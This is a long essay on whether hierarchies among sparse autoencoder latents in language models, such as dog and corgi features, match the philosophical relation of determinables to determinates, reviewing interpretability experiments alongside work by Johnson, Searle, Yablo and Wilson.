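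The hypothesis is hard to apply to a hierarchy because it is unclear which concepts are basic. "Dog" could be a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and a model need not use either level consistently. A model may also act on a category without storing it anywhere. A chess program can find the stronger of two moves through a long search, although no part of the program encodes why that move is better. Similarly, a language model could treat corgis, poodles and terriers alike because each breed's direction has similar effects in later layers. A narrow SAE might then learn a dog latent that summarises the model's behaviour well, even though the model has no direction for "dog".

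### Predictive and taxonomic containment

The relation between two latents can also differ from the relation between the features they represent. Absorption removes containments that hold among the features, and dense latents add meaningless ones. Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, tried to measure how many containments in an SAE hierarchy relate a kind to a subkind.

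One study trained SAEs on four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven points in each model's training. It linked a broader latent to a narrower one if the broader latent fired on a large enough share of the narrower latent's tokens and the two fired together more than twice as often as chance predicts. In Pythia-160M, 51 latents, called carriers, persisted through most of training. The network around the carriers had 916 of these containment links.

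For each link, they compared the eight tokens that most strongly activated each of the two latents. They called the link taxonomic if the latents shared at least four of these tokens, and predictive otherwise, meaning that one latent's firing helps predict the context in which the other fires. They classified 99.6% of the links as predictive and about four links as taxonomic. On average, linked latents shared less than half a token out of eight.

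Eight tokens are too few to show whether one latent fires on every input that activates another. The strongest tokens for an animal latent might be "lion", "horse" and "cat", while those for a corgi latent would be spellings of "corgi". The two lists could share no tokens even if the animal latent fired on every mention of a corgi.

A rough calculation shows how badly the test can fail. Stecher and colleagues sampled 20,000 token positions. In Pythia-410M, the median broad latent fired on 4.8% of them, or 960 positions, and the median narrow one on 0.9%, or 180. Suppose the broad latent fires at all 180 of the narrow latent's positions, but the two latents' activation strengths are unrelated. Their top eight positions would then have an average of 8 × 8/960, or about 0.07, in common. The same token can occur at many positions, so the lists of tokens would overlap more than this, but a true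 kind and subkind would still usually share fewer than four tokens. Partial absorption of the parent makes failure even more likely.

The test therefore mainly detects pairs that respond most strongly to the same words, so it is closer to a test for duplicates. It also classed 95.2% of 3,409 links outside the carrier network as predictive. Running it on pairs where containment is certain, such as a letter and a word that starts with it, would be a useful check.

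Stecher and colleagues give better evidence for their conclusion in a worked example about a carrier that responds to words that frame a sentence, such as "Although" and "However". They judge that only three of the broad latents under it are real specialisations, and attribute the other containments to how words are distributed in text. A latent further down responds to nouns such as "leader". Stecher and colleagues also rely on short lists of tokens for these judgments, but they at least compare meanings. Zhang and colleagues' work on concept lattices also suggests that most such links are not taxonomic, although about a third of their pairs passed as a kind and subkind at comparable firing rates.

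Because Stecher and colleagues included the model before any training, their data also show how much containment a random network produces. The counts for Pythia-160M, added over four layers, are:

| | Before training | After 1,000 steps | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active latents | 3,327 | 3,198 | 2,408 |
| Broad latents, with at least ten narrower ones under them | 190 | 751 | 254 |
| Share of active latents in the carrier network | 2% | 31% | 64% |

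The random network already had 190 broad latents, compared with 254 after training. Part of the drop after the first 1,000 steps comes from the last layer, where the SAE had almost no active latents by the end of training. Without that layer, the counts are 161 before training and 254 after. These comparisons are approximate because the threshold for a link changed between checkpoints, but nested firings clearly do not require a trained model.

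The rise from 2% to 64% is weaker evidence that training creates the hierarchy than it appears. Stecher and colleagues selected the carriers for persisting through the later checkpoints, whether or not they were active before training, so the measure is biased towards those checkpoints. They also report that about 35% of the eventual carriers in Pythia-160M were already weakly active in the random network, so training partly strengthened a structure that was already there.

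### Stitching dictionaries of different widths

The assumption that another reasonable method would find the same relations is the easiest to test, since a researcher can train another SAE. Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different widths by moving latents from one to another, which they call stitching. They compute the cosine similarity between each decoder direction in the wider SAE and the closest one in the narrower SAE. If it is below a threshold (0.7 for GPT-2 small), they call the latent novel and add it to the narrower SAE. Otherwise they call it a reconstruction latent and swap it in, along with any related ones, for the latents it resembles.

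The eight SAEs for GPT-2 small had widths from 768 to 98,304. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 were novel compared with the SAE half its size. One of them responds to "make sure", and its cosine similarity with the closest latents in the smaller SAE is only about 0.3. The smaller SAE's error is 0.59 higher where this latent fires than elsewhere, twice the increase in the larger SAE. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller SAE reduced its error by almost 10%, so it had been missing information. Stitching also worked between two Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, although the threshold had to be 0.4.

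Swapping in reconstruction latents from the larger SAE usually lowered L0, because that SAE represents similar information with fewer active latents. Some of these latents came from feature splitting, but others each resembled several latents in the smaller SAE. The links between latents at the two widths therefore don't form a tree. Bricken and colleagues had also found this.

Stitching can class a latent as novel even when it is a child of a latent already in the smaller SAE. For example, a faithful dog latent is orthogonal to the animal latent, so adding it to a smaller SAE that had only the animal latent would improve the reconstruction, and stitching would class it as novel. Stitching shows that the smaller SAE lacked information, but not whether that information belongs under one of its existing latents.

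### Decomposing latents into further latents

Leask and colleagues also tested whether the latents in a wide SAE are basic units. They used the second SAE that broke the Einstein latent into pieces, which they call a meta-SAE. It had 2,304 meta-latents, and they trained it on the 49,152 decoder directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small. It used about four meta-latents per direction and explained 55% of the variance.

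GPT-4o-mini was used to check whether the meta-latents made sense. Given descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, it picked the matching latent from five options for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. Replacing each meta-latent's direction with the closest one from such an SAE and retraining the encoder made the meta-SAE only slightly less accurate. The latents in the wide SAE are therefore partly combinations of what a narrower SAE would learn.

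Only some of these pieces are broader kinds. The latent for the Android operating system decomposed into "mobile phones", "operating systems" and "Californian cities". Android is an operating system, but it is only associated with California. The pieces of the rugby latent included sports activities, references to Ireland and words starting with R. A researcher who treated every meta-latent as a parent would get a hierarchy that mixes kinds with associations and spelling.

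Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete set of basic units. This alone doesn't rule out a hierarchy in the model. One SAE may have a latent for "animal" and another may have latents for breeds of dog, and these could be different levels of the same hierarchy. It would be stronger evidence against a hierarchy in the model if two SAEs had latents for the same two concepts but differed in whether one contains the other. This does happen when L0 changes, as the coverage of narrower latents by first-letter latents showed.

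### Training again from a different seed

Another control changes only the random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights. Paulo and Belrose compared pairs of SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. They matched the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, and counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on a layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. Two with 131,000 latents each, trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Even when they compared nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the others.

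Many of the unmatched latents had good descriptions, so one training run misses latents that a researcher would have found meaningful. The fraction of latents shared between runs fell as the SAEs became wider and as L0 rose, and it was higher in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty. The L1 penalty may help explain why Leask and colleagues found much better agreement. In their L1-trained SAEs for GPT-2 small, 94% of latents had a close match in another SAE of the same width.

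Gerasimov and colleagues measured the same trade-off on GPT-2:

| SAE type | Sparsity (L0) | Variance explained | Latents found in at least 95% of runs | Latents found in at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |
| TopK trained at several sparsity levels at once | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |

In the main TopK setting, more training reduced the share of unstable latents, but the share levelled off at about 8%. The SAE trained at several sparsity levels resembles the design that gave Grandien and colleagues their best graphs, so better hierarchies and better reproducibility may go together. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also warns that an SAE can function well without learning reproducible latents.

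In a hierarchy, broad latents are probably more reproducible than narrow ones, so a second training run is more likely to find the same parent than all of the same children. Gerasimov and colleagues found that stable latents fired on 0.44% of tokens on average, compared with 0.18% for unstable ones. Descriptions of stable latents more often mentioned phrases or broad groups of meanings. For unstable latents, 39% of descriptions mentioned a substring, compared with 11% for stable ones.

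A link reappears only if both of its latents do. If 30% of latents had a match, and parents and children matched independently, both ends of a link would have a match only 9% of the time. The real figure could be higher, since latents that fire often tend to have a match, and parents fire often.

Even then, two latents can both match across SAEs while the relation between them differs. The faithful and absorbing codes from the two-feature example would show this if they came from two seeds. The animal latents have the same decoder direction, p, but their encoder directions are p and p − c, which have a cosine similarity of 0.71. The dog latents have the same encoder direction, c, but their decoder directions are c and (p + c)/√2, which also have a similarity of 0.71. Both latents would just pass the 0.7 threshold and count as shared. Yet the animal latent's coverage of the dog latent is 100%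 in the faithful SAE and zero in the absorbing one.

Matching latents one at a time therefore can't show whether hierarchies are reproducible. A better test would be to take the parent–child pairs from one SAE, find their counterparts in another, and measure coverage again on the same tokens.

Unstable latents can still reflect real structure. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable latents from different runs lay in similar subspaces, even when individual directions didn't match. They reproduced this with synthetic data containing 100 features, 20 of which shared a two-dimensional subspace. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but a latent for one of these 20 reappeared in another run only about a quarter of the time. Something similar could happen with the time of year. If each SAE divided the circle into different stretches, the parent would be real and reproducible,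 but the children would depend on the seed.

The same measure also distinguished trained networks from random ones. In SAEs for a randomly initialised GPT-2, few latents were stable and most were unstable, although many still had good descriptions. Stability is therefore better evidence that a latent reflects something the model has learned than a good description is.

Agreement among the Gemma Scope SAEs is not evidence of this kind. Paulo and Belrose report that the Google DeepMind team told them every SAE in the collection started from the same random seed.

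### What interventions and recurrence can support

Stecher and colleagues found some evidence that links between latents reflect more than overlapping firings. They chose the links using only the firings, yet in Pythia-410M the decoder directions of linked latents were typically 4.3 times as similar as those of unlinked carriers from the same two layers. A shared parent component could explain this. So could a single feature that the model carries from one layer to the next, because it would produce two latents with similar firings and similar directions.

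They also removed whole groups of latents across all four layers and measured how much worse the model predicted text. The increases in prediction loss, measured in nats, were:

| Latents removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Carriers | 0.90 | 0.52 |
| Latents with at least ten narrower ones under them that did not persist | 0.57 | 0.14 |
| Latents with no narrower ones under them, matched for how often they fired | −0.01 | 0.24 |

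The carriers matter most in both models, but having narrower latents under them doesn't explain this. In Pythia-410M, latents with none under them mattered more than latents that had at least ten but did not persist. In Pythia-160M, the effect came mostly from carriers that are hard to interpret. Removing the 19 with poor labels, many of which respond to encoding errors and fragments of characters, raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the 32 with better labels raised it by 0.001. The experiment shows that some broad latents are important to the model, but not that the model uses a hierarchy of meanings. The *HiPACE* interventions had a similar limit, because adding a child's direction promoted the parent category as much as adding the parent's own direction did.

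Intervening on a relation requires removing the parent's component from a child and checking what the model can no longer do. The first-letter experiment did this for "short" and S. An equivalent test for "corgi" would remove only the "dog" component and check whether the model loses general information about dogs but keeps information specific to corgis.

Some findings recur across models. One Pythia model had 51 carriers and the other had 49, and the count changed by at most 12% with other seeds. The geometry that Park and colleagues found in Gemma-2B was largely similar in LLaMA-3-8B. A pattern that recurs like this is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But similar counts don't show that the same links recur, and models trained on similar text may agree because of the text. Agreement can also come from the method. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in SAEs for Gemma, Qwen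 and Llama models because all of those SAEs were trained to be sparse.

### Several accurate decompositions

Another reply is that a hierarchy can belong to the model without being the only correct one. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, criticise the search for one true decomposition of a network. Biologists describe a neuron's firing as a single activity in one explanation and as the opening and closing of ion channels in another, and neither description makes the other wrong. On this view, feature splitting is a problem only if we assume that one level must be the real one. Paulo and Belrose reach a similar position from their own results, describing SAEs as finding useful ways to divide activation space into categories that researchers can divide further.

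This reply works well when SAEs differ in level of detail. An SAE with a single latent for dogs and a second SAE with a latent for each breed can both be accurate, so requiring every reasonable method to find the same latents is too strict. The reply works less well when two SAEs differ on a relation at the same level of detail. The faithful and absorbing codes are equally accurate, but the dog latent's firing implies the animal latent's only in the faithful code.

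Williams and colleagues propose judging decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By that standard, the faithful code is better. Switching off its animal latent removes "animal" from every input, including those about dogs. In the absorbing code, the dog latent still adds "animal" to inputs about dogs after the animal latent is switched off.

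## What are determinables and determinates?

Determination is the relation of scarlet to red and of red to colour. The more specific property is the determinate and the less specific one is its determinable, so red is a determinate of colour and a determinable of scarlet.

### "Red is a colour" and "Plato is a man"

The modern use of these terms comes from the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson. In *Logic, Part I* (1921), he compared the sentences "Red is a colour" and "Plato is a man". Both seem to place one item in a class. Plato belongs with other men because the adjective "human" is true of them all. Johnson thought there was no further adjective that is true of red, green and yellow and explains why they all count as colours.

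In his view, colours belong together because of the way they differ. Something can be both red and circular, but a surface that is red all over can't also be blue. The differences between colours can also be compared. Red differs more from yellow than from orange, but it makes no sense to ask whether red is closer to circular or to square.

Johnson also noticed that understanding a broader term is only sometimes enough to work out what it covers. Anyone who understands "less than 4" can work out that it covers 3, 2 and 1, but someone can understand "apostle of Jesus" without knowing that Peter and John were apostles.

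He used numbers to show how much a determinate settles. If two collections have twelve members each, they share all their other numerical properties, such as being divisible by 4. "Greater than 7" settles much less. The twelve apostles and the nine muses both number more than 7, but only the number of apostles is divisible by 4.

### The usual marks of determination

Later philosophers extended Johnson's observations into a longer list, which Jessica Wilson sets out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates*. Some of the marks have possible exceptions:

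| Mark | Example | Possible exception |
|---|---|---|
| Greater specificity | to be scarlet is to be red in a specific way | – |
| Inheritance | whatever is scarlet is also red and coloured | – |
| Some determinate required | whatever is coloured has some specific colour | an imagined speckled hen with no particular number of spots |
| Incompatibility at the same level | nothing is both red and blue all over | a sauce that is both sweet and sour |
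| Similarity and difference in one respect | red is more like orange than like blue, in respect of colour | it is unclear whether a pentagon is more like a square or a hexagon |

A determinate is more specific than its determinable. This makes determination asymmetric, because scarlet can't be both more and less specific than red. It also makes determination transitive. Scarlet is a way of being red, and red is a way of being coloured, so scarlet is a way of being coloured.

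Determinates exclude each other only when they are at the same level. Red and scarlet are both determinates of colour, and a ruby can be both. Red, blue and yellow are at one level, while scarlet, navy and buttercup are at a finer one. If a coloured thing must have a determinate at every level, and determinates at the same level exclude each other, it has exactly one at each level. Wilson suggests that an iridescent feather may be an exception, because it is red from one angle and blue from another, and neither is more truly its colour than the other.

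A hierarchy of determinables also has a top. Johnson held that colour, shape and pitch don't fall under any higher determinable. If colour and shape were both determinates of "property", they would have to be incompatible, but a tomato is both coloured and shaped.

In his encyclopedia entry *Determinables and Determinates*, John Searle (1967) calls a property at the top of the hierarchy an absolute determinable. He argues that its determinates presuppose it. For example, "The number seventeen is red" and "The number seventeen is not red" both sound odd because numbers can't have a colour.

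### Three other relations

The traditional definition of a species combines a genus with a differentia, an independent property that distinguishes the species from the rest of the genus. For example, in the definition of "man" as "rational animal", "animal" is the genus and "rational" is the differentia. Searle points out that we can say humans are animals that are rational, but we can't similarly complete "red things are coloured things that are …", because only a word that means "red" would fit.

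Such a definition also doesn't show which part is the genus. Leibniz observed that the two parts can swap roles, so "man" could equally be defined as a rational thing that is also an animal. Red and colour can't be swapped in this way.

Real classifications may be closer to determination than the textbook definition suggests. Johnson argued that the property that seems new often belongs to a determinable the genus already had. His example was the division of plants by their number of cotyledons, or seed leaves. Every plant in the scheme has none, one or two, so moving from "plant" to "dicotyledon" only makes an existing property more determinate. Johnson allowed for exceptions such as petal form, which can't be specified for a plant with no petals.

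A conjunction such as "red triangle" adds an independent property to red. Being a triangle is not a more specific way of being red, since a red triangle and a red square can be the same shade.

A disjunction has the opposite problem, because its alternatives need not have anything in common. Searle's 1959 example is "yellow" and "yellow or angry". "Yellow" is more specific, but being yellow is not a way of being yellow-or-angry in the sense that it is a way of being coloured. Yellowness and anger are not alike in any relevant respect, and the same person could be both yellow and angry.

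### Searle's criterion

In the same paper, Searle proposed a definition based on what one term entails about another. A is a specifier of B if A entails B but B does not entail A. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he then defined A as a determinate of B if and only if:

1. A is a specifier of B and is not a conjunction;
2. for every other such specifier of B, either one entails the other or the two exclude each other.

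"Red" meets both conditions for being a determinate of "coloured" when we compare it with other colour names. "Scarlet" entails "red", and "blue" excludes it. "Yellow" fails the second condition for being a determinate of "yellow or angry", because it neither entails nor excludes "angry", which is another specifier of that disjunction.

Properties that divide colours in a different way are a problem for the definition. "Dark in colour" entails "coloured", and it doesn't seem to be a conjunction. But some reds are dark and others are not, so "red" neither entails nor excludes "dark in colour". Applied strictly, the second condition would stop red from being a determinate of colour.

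Searle's separate test for levels also fails. It places two determinates of colour at the same level if neither is a specifier of the other. This correctly puts scarlet and red at different levels, but it puts red at the same level as buttercup, a shade of yellow. In his 1967 entry, Searle wrote that it was not clear how far formal definitions such as his own had succeeded.

### Yablo's modal condition

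Stephen Yablo argued in 1992 that determination should not depend on what people can infer from the meanings of words. Water is H₂O, although nobody could discover this just by thinking about the word "water". In the same way, one property might determine another without our concepts revealing it. He therefore stated a condition in terms of what is possible. P determines Q only if:

1. necessarily, whatever has P also has Q;
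2. possibly, something has Q but lacks P.

Scarlet and red meet both parts of the condition. A scarlet thing has to be red, but a red thing could be crimson instead. The condition is necessary because having P would not be a way of having Q if something could have P without Q, and P would not be the more specific property if nothing could have Q without P.

The condition is not sufficient, because other relations meet it too. Anything red and round must be red, anything yellow must be yellow-or-angry, and any rational animal must be an animal, but the reverse does not hold in any of these cases. The condition shows that one property is narrower than another, but not how.

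A rule against conjunctions would help only if we had a clear account of what counts as a conjunction, and logic alone can't provide one. Suppose "squarlet" means "scarlet, or else square and not red". Something can be squarlet without being red, and red without being squarlet, so the two properties look independent. Yet "red and squarlet" applies to exactly the scarlet things. To avoid counting scarlet as a conjunction, we have to reject squarlet as artificial, and Yablo's condition gives no reason to do so.

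### Determinables as spaces

Johnson had noted that colours vary in hue, brightness and saturation. We need all three to specify a colour exactly, but none can occur alone. Eric Funkhouser (2006) based a model of determination on such dimensions. A property's dimensions are the ways its determinates can differ with regard to that property, and each dimension is an axis of a space.

The whole space of hue, saturation and brightness represents colour. A point in it represents an exact shade, and a region represents a less specific colour such as red. For example, we could measure hue as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees and the other two from 0 to 100. Red might then cover hues within 15 degrees of 0 at high saturation, and scarlet might cover a smaller region inside it.

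In this model, B determines A if and only if:

1. A and B have the same dimensions;
2. B has all the features of A that can't vary, such as having three sides in the case of triangles;
3. the space of B is a proper part of the space of A.

The first condition excludes "red and round" as a determinate of red, because being round involves dimensions of shape as well as those of colour. The third makes determination transitive, and also asymmetric, since two regions can't each lie strictly inside the other. Regions that don't overlap represent incompatible colours, and the closer the regions are, the more similar the colours.

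The model also explains why "dark in colour" caused trouble for Searle's criterion. Dark colours occupy a region of low brightness that overlaps the regions for red, blue and green, so "red" and "dark in colour" can both be determinates of colour without excluding each other. Determinates are incompatible only if we divide the space into regions that don't overlap.

However, the three conditions don't limit the shape of a region, so a region made up of one patch of scarlet and one of navy would count as a determinate of colour. Ruling it out would take a further condition, for example that the region be in one piece. Using distances also assumes that determinates can be compared systematically, which is doubtful for shapes and smells.

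### Are determinables real?

*Can determinable properties earn their keep?* discusses whether there are determinable properties, such as being coloured, in addition to maximally specific ones, such as having a length of exactly 2.5 millimetres. The dispute is about properties, since everyone accepts that there are less specific words such as "coloured". Johnson described it as a universally adopted postulate that things are absolutely determinate. On that view, we call something "red" instead of naming its exact shade only because our senses and instruments are limited.

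If there are no determinables, red and blue can't share one, which fits Johnson's claim that they share no further adjective. But his reasons for the claim are open to question. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Determinables and Determinates*, he assumed that sharing a determinable would be like sharing a part. Taking colour away from red would then have to leave some independent property behind, and there doesn't seem to be one. Arthur Prior argued in 1949 that determinates do have something in common. Red and blue both characterise things in respect of their colour, just as triangular and square do in respect of their shape.

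Another option is to accept determinables but identify each with a long disjunction of exact determinates. Being coloured would then be the property of having this exact shade, or that one, and so on. This explains why anything coloured must have a specific colour. But as Gideon Rosen pointed out, someone can know what blue is without ever having thought of cerulean, one of the shades in the disjunction for blue.

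Perception gives some reason to accept determinables as properties in their own right. Suppose we line up colour patches so that each looks the same as its neighbours, although the first and last look different. If we saw the exact shade of every patch, neighbouring patches would look different. So we seem to see something less specific than an exact shade. A critic can reply that the patches have exact shades and only our experience of them is imprecise. Wilson answers that our experience is also part of reality, so something would still have a determinable property.

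Scientific laws provide another argument against reducing determinables to determinates. Newton's law of gravitation relates mass, distance and force in general, including values that no actual object has. David Armstrong argued in 1997 that a list of the exact values that do occur can't explain what the law implies about the others. He later returned to the view that determinables reduce to determinates.

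Even philosophers who accept determinables usually regard them as less fundamental than determinates, because the exact shades of objects seem to settle which objects are red. Wilson challenges this view in *Fundamental Determinables* (2012). A particular instance of red could have been maroon instead of scarlet, and she argues that the exact shades don't settle this fact. One worry is that the same argument would make tables fundamental, since a table could also have been different in many ways, and few people would call tables fundamental.

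### Do determinables and determinates compete as causes?

Yablo used determination to address a problem about the mind. If a state of someone's brain is enough to make them cry out, their pain seems to play no part in causing the cry. The argument assumes that a sufficient cause excludes other causes of the same effect. Yablo replied that this assumption can't be right for determinables and their determinates.

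Yablo's point is easiest to see with Sophie, a pigeon trained to peck at red things, who pecks at a scarlet patch. The patch's being scarlet is enough to make her peck, but that doesn't mean its being red has no effect. Menzies explains in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation* that Yablo then compared the relation between mental and neural properties to that between determinables and determinates. If pain is a determinable of the brain state, the brain state doesn't exclude it as a cause, just as scarlet doesn't exclude red.

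Wilson and others explain the lack of competition in terms of causal powers. Suppose another pigeon, Alice, pecks only at scarlet things. Then scarlet has the power to make either pigeon peck, while red has the power to make only Sophie peck. If each of red's powers is also one of scarlet's, then Sophie's peck comes from a single power that both properties share.

Carl Gillett and Bradley Rives see this overlap as a reason to reject determinables. According to The Brains Blog's *Do Determinables Exist?*, they argue that positing both properties counts the same powers twice, when the determinate alone would account for them all. A reply in The Brains Blog's *Do Determinables Exist? (2)* is that this problem arises only if a property is something more than the powers it contributes. That may answer the double-counting objection, but it doesn't show that we need determinables to explain the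 pigeons' behaviour.

It is also unclear whether Yablo's full account keeps determinables and determinates from competing. He held that a very specific property can include details that don't contribute to the effect. Sophie would have pecked at crimson too, so the patch being red seems more relevant than it being scarlet. Bacchini (2011) notes that, by the exclusion principle, the most specific properties might then fail to be causes. Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, counts Yablo's account among those on which mental states compete with their physical realizers. He argues that all such accounts face counterexamples, which accounts without competition avoid.

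Others accept that red and scarlet don't compete but deny that pain and brain states are related in the same way. Different shades of red differ in colour, but two different brain states might produce exactly the same pain. Douglas Ehring concluded in 1996 that such states can't be determinates of pain. *Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) adds that the relation between mental and physical properties doesn't meet the requirement that determinates of the same determinable exclude each other.

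Wilson replies to Ehring's objection with the case of metamers, colours that match in hue, saturation and brightness but differ physically. She argues that a determinable can have different dimensions in different sciences. Two brain states could then match in the dimensions used for pain in psychology but differ in those used in a physical science. This reply weakens the requirement that determinates differ in respect of their determinable, because the requirement will exclude far fewer cases if scientists in any field can add a dimension whenever they find a difference.

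## Are narrower features determinates of broader ones?

A corgi latent may fire only where a dog latent fires, just as scarlet occurs only where red does. Williams and colleagues note that influential work on causal abstraction, which relates high-level and low-level descriptions of a network, cites Yablo's 1992 paper. But no one appears to have published a comparison of determination with the relation between SAE latents, so what follows is a new argument that critics have not yet tested.

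Determination holds between properties, and a latent is not a property. Williams and colleagues distinguish the vehicle of a representation, the internal part that carries the information, from its content, which is what the information is about. A latent is a vehicle, so it can't be a determinate of another latent, just as the word "scarlet" is not a determinate of the word "red". The contents of two latents can stand in that relation, so we can ask whether they do and whether any measurement on the latents would show it.

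Comparing sets of inputs is not enough to show that a narrower feature is a determinate of a broader one. If a concept is just a set of examples, as Zhang and colleagues assume, then "scarlet" and "red and squarlet" are the same concept, and there is no further fact about whether scarlet is a conjunction. If determination differs from other kinds of containment, we need some other evidence to identify it.

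### Specificity

Activation coverage, the obvious measure of specificity, is a frequency in a sample. Determination requires more than this. For scarlet to be a determinate of red, it must be impossible for anything to be scarlet without being red. A Tree SAE comes closer to meeting this requirement than a sample can, because its gate prevents a child latent from firing without its parent on any input. The parent can still fire without the child, so every parent-child pair in use meets both halves of Yablo's condition, if we apply the condition to firings.

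The time latent and its child for words such as "Republican" meet Yablo's condition, because the gate lets the child fire only when its parent does. But Yablo did not intend the condition to be sufficient for determination, and here it holds between unrelated contents.

Results are also mixed without a gate. In a TopK SAE for GPT-2 small, Cao and colleagues examined five latents that one broader latent covered at least 98% of the time. All five were related to it in meaning. In a Matryoshka SAE, one of two latents with equally high coverage represented something unrelated. Low coverage is also inconclusive, because absorption can reduce a true pair's coverage to zero.

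Activation strengths offer a stricter test in principle. Grandien and colleagues treat a latent's activation as the strength of the evidence for its concept. Nobody can reasonably be surer that a patch is scarlet than that it is red, so the latent for a determinable should activate at least as strongly as the latent for its determinate on every input. Grandien and colleagues require this only on average, because a picture can show an egg clearly while leaving it uncertain whether the egg is a chicken's.

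That exception suggests that "chicken" and "egg" are not a determinable and a determinate. The test is harder to apply to real latents because their activations have no common scale, so a value of 5 on one latent need not mean more confidence than a 3 on another. Kinds would also pass the test, since evidence that something is a corgi is also evidence that it is a dog.

### Incompatibility

If red and blue are incompatible, latents for them should not respond to the same surface. The closest measurement comes from Cao and colleagues' Tree SAEs, where sibling latents fired together at a rate of less than 3%.

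The strength of this evidence depends on what the 3% is a share of. In the two-level Tree SAE with an L0 of 32, about 26 of the 6,144 first-level latents and 6 of the 18,432 second-level latents are active on each token. An average first-level latent therefore fires on 0.42% of tokens and an average second-level latent on 0.03%, or about 8% of an average parent's firings. If siblings fired independently whenever their parent was active, one would accompany another about 8% of the time. A rate of 3% would then be below chance, but above the zero expected if siblings were strictly incompatible.

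But if the rate is the share of the parent's firings on which two given siblings fire together, 3% is well above the 0.6% or so expected by chance. Such estimates of chance are rough, because real latents vary widely in how often they fire. The result therefore gives little reason to think that siblings exclude each other.

A more basic difficulty is that determinates exclude each other only within one thing at one time, while a latent responds to a whole token or image. If a photograph shows a red car next to a blue one, latents for both colours should fire, even though no surface is both red and blue. *HiPACE* allows several children to be present at once, which suits such inputs and is consistent with determinates excluding each other. A better test would use inputs with a single object, such as images of one uniformly coloured patch.

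Sibling latents can overlap and still be determinates of the same broader one. In the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, trained on CLIP, a latent's overlap with its closest sibling averaged 0.485 at the second level, compared with 0.065 at the top level, where latents have no real parent in common. Grandien and colleagues suggest that the higher overlap may reflect duplicates. But determinates that divide the same space differently also overlap, as "red" and "dark in colour" do, and the overlap score doesn't distinguish them from duplicates.

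Kinds such as dog and cat exclude each other, as determinates do, since no animal is both. So even if narrower features excluded each other perfectly, that would not show whether they are determinates of the broader feature or species of a genus.

### The need for a determinate

Anything coloured has some specific colour. Likewise, if narrower features are determinates of broader ones, a parent feature should be active only when at least one of its children is. Refinement frequency measures how often an active parent has an active child. Even in the Matryoshka SAE with nested sparsity, which did well on this measure, the broadest latents rarely fired together with any of their children.

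A parent latent may properly fire alone when the dictionary has no latent for the relevant child. For example, a turquoise vase may activate only a general colour latent if the SAE has no latent for turquoise, even though the vase is still turquoise.

Grandien and colleagues also allow for inputs that present the parent in a generic form. A dog in the world has a definite height and coat, but the sentence "the dog barked" specifies neither, so a language model can represent a dog without representing any particular height. An imagined speckled hen can likewise have no particular number of spots. The rule applies to things, and the content of a representation can break it even when the properties are a determinable and its determinates. Low refinement frequency is therefore poor evidence against determination, and high frequency is ambiguous because near-duplicates raise it.

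These measurements establish little on their own, as the H-SAE shows. By design, a child fires only when its parent does, and an active parent always has exactly one child selected, so siblings never fire together. We would expect this pattern if the parent were a determinable and its children were determinates at the next level. But in an H-SAE that Grandien and colleagues trained on images, a latent for environmental scenes and pollution had children with no clear connection to it, and one child had no recognisable concept. These latents fired in the expected pattern even though they did not represent properties that could be related as determinable and determinate.

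### Similarity in one respect

Red is more like orange than like blue, and the comparison concerns colour alone. Of the marks of determination, this kind of similarity best distinguishes it from other relations, but existing scores measure it least well.

The meaning of Grandien and colleagues' sibling similarity score depends on the image model. In a TopK SAE, the average similarity between latents was 0.61 on CLIP and 0.03 on DINOv2, so a score of 0.65 would be unremarkable for CLIP but striking for DINOv2. A high score also doesn't show in what respect siblings are alike. The children of the "pool" latent share little besides a name, so "swimming pool or billiards" is closer to a disjunction like "yellow or angry" than to a determinable like "coloured".

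The dimensions of the space the child features occupy would be more informative. If colours differ only in hue, saturation and brightness, representations of a hundred shades could fit in a three-dimensional space, with similar shades close together. A hundred alternatives that are all equally far apart would need 99 dimensions, and none would lie between two others. The representations of weekdays, which form a circle, have the structure we would expect of determinates.

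Cao and colleagues have begun to examine such spaces. They took activation vectors from GPT-2 small on which a parent's child latents fired and projected them onto the two directions in which the vectors varied most. They projected the child latents' encoder directions onto the same plane. In two of the three examples they discuss, these directions pointed toward the matching clusters of activation vectors. In the third, one direction pointed the opposite way from its cluster. They suggest that such failures usually occur because the children fire on the same vectors or because the projection fails to separate them.

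These plots suggest that the encoder separates the child features, as it would have to whether they were dogs and cats or shades of red. The plots can't show how many dimensions the child features span, because projecting onto a plane always leaves two. One would have to count the dimensions and then check whether distances match an independent ordering, such as people's judgments of which colours are alike.

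### Six pairs

We can classify the usual examples by looking at the properties themselves, before asking what any latent does. The most useful question, which comes from Searle's unfinished sentence about red things, is whether adding some independent property to the broader property gives the narrower one.

| Broader and narrower | Does the narrower require the broader? | Are siblings ordered in one respect? | Is there an independent addition? | Relation |
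|---|---|---|---|---|
| colour, red | yes | yes, in colour | no | determination |
| day of the week, Monday | yes | yes, by place in the week | no | determination |
| punctuation mark, comma | yes | only in part | yes, its shape | genus and species |
| dog, corgi | yes | only loosely | in part, such as short legs | genus and species |
| starts with S, the word "short" | yes | no | yes, its meaning and other letters | neither |
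| tennis, tennis racket | no | no | yes, being a racket | neither |

Red is the standard example of a determinate, but a latent for the word "red" would be a poor one because it might fire on "red tape", where no colour is present.

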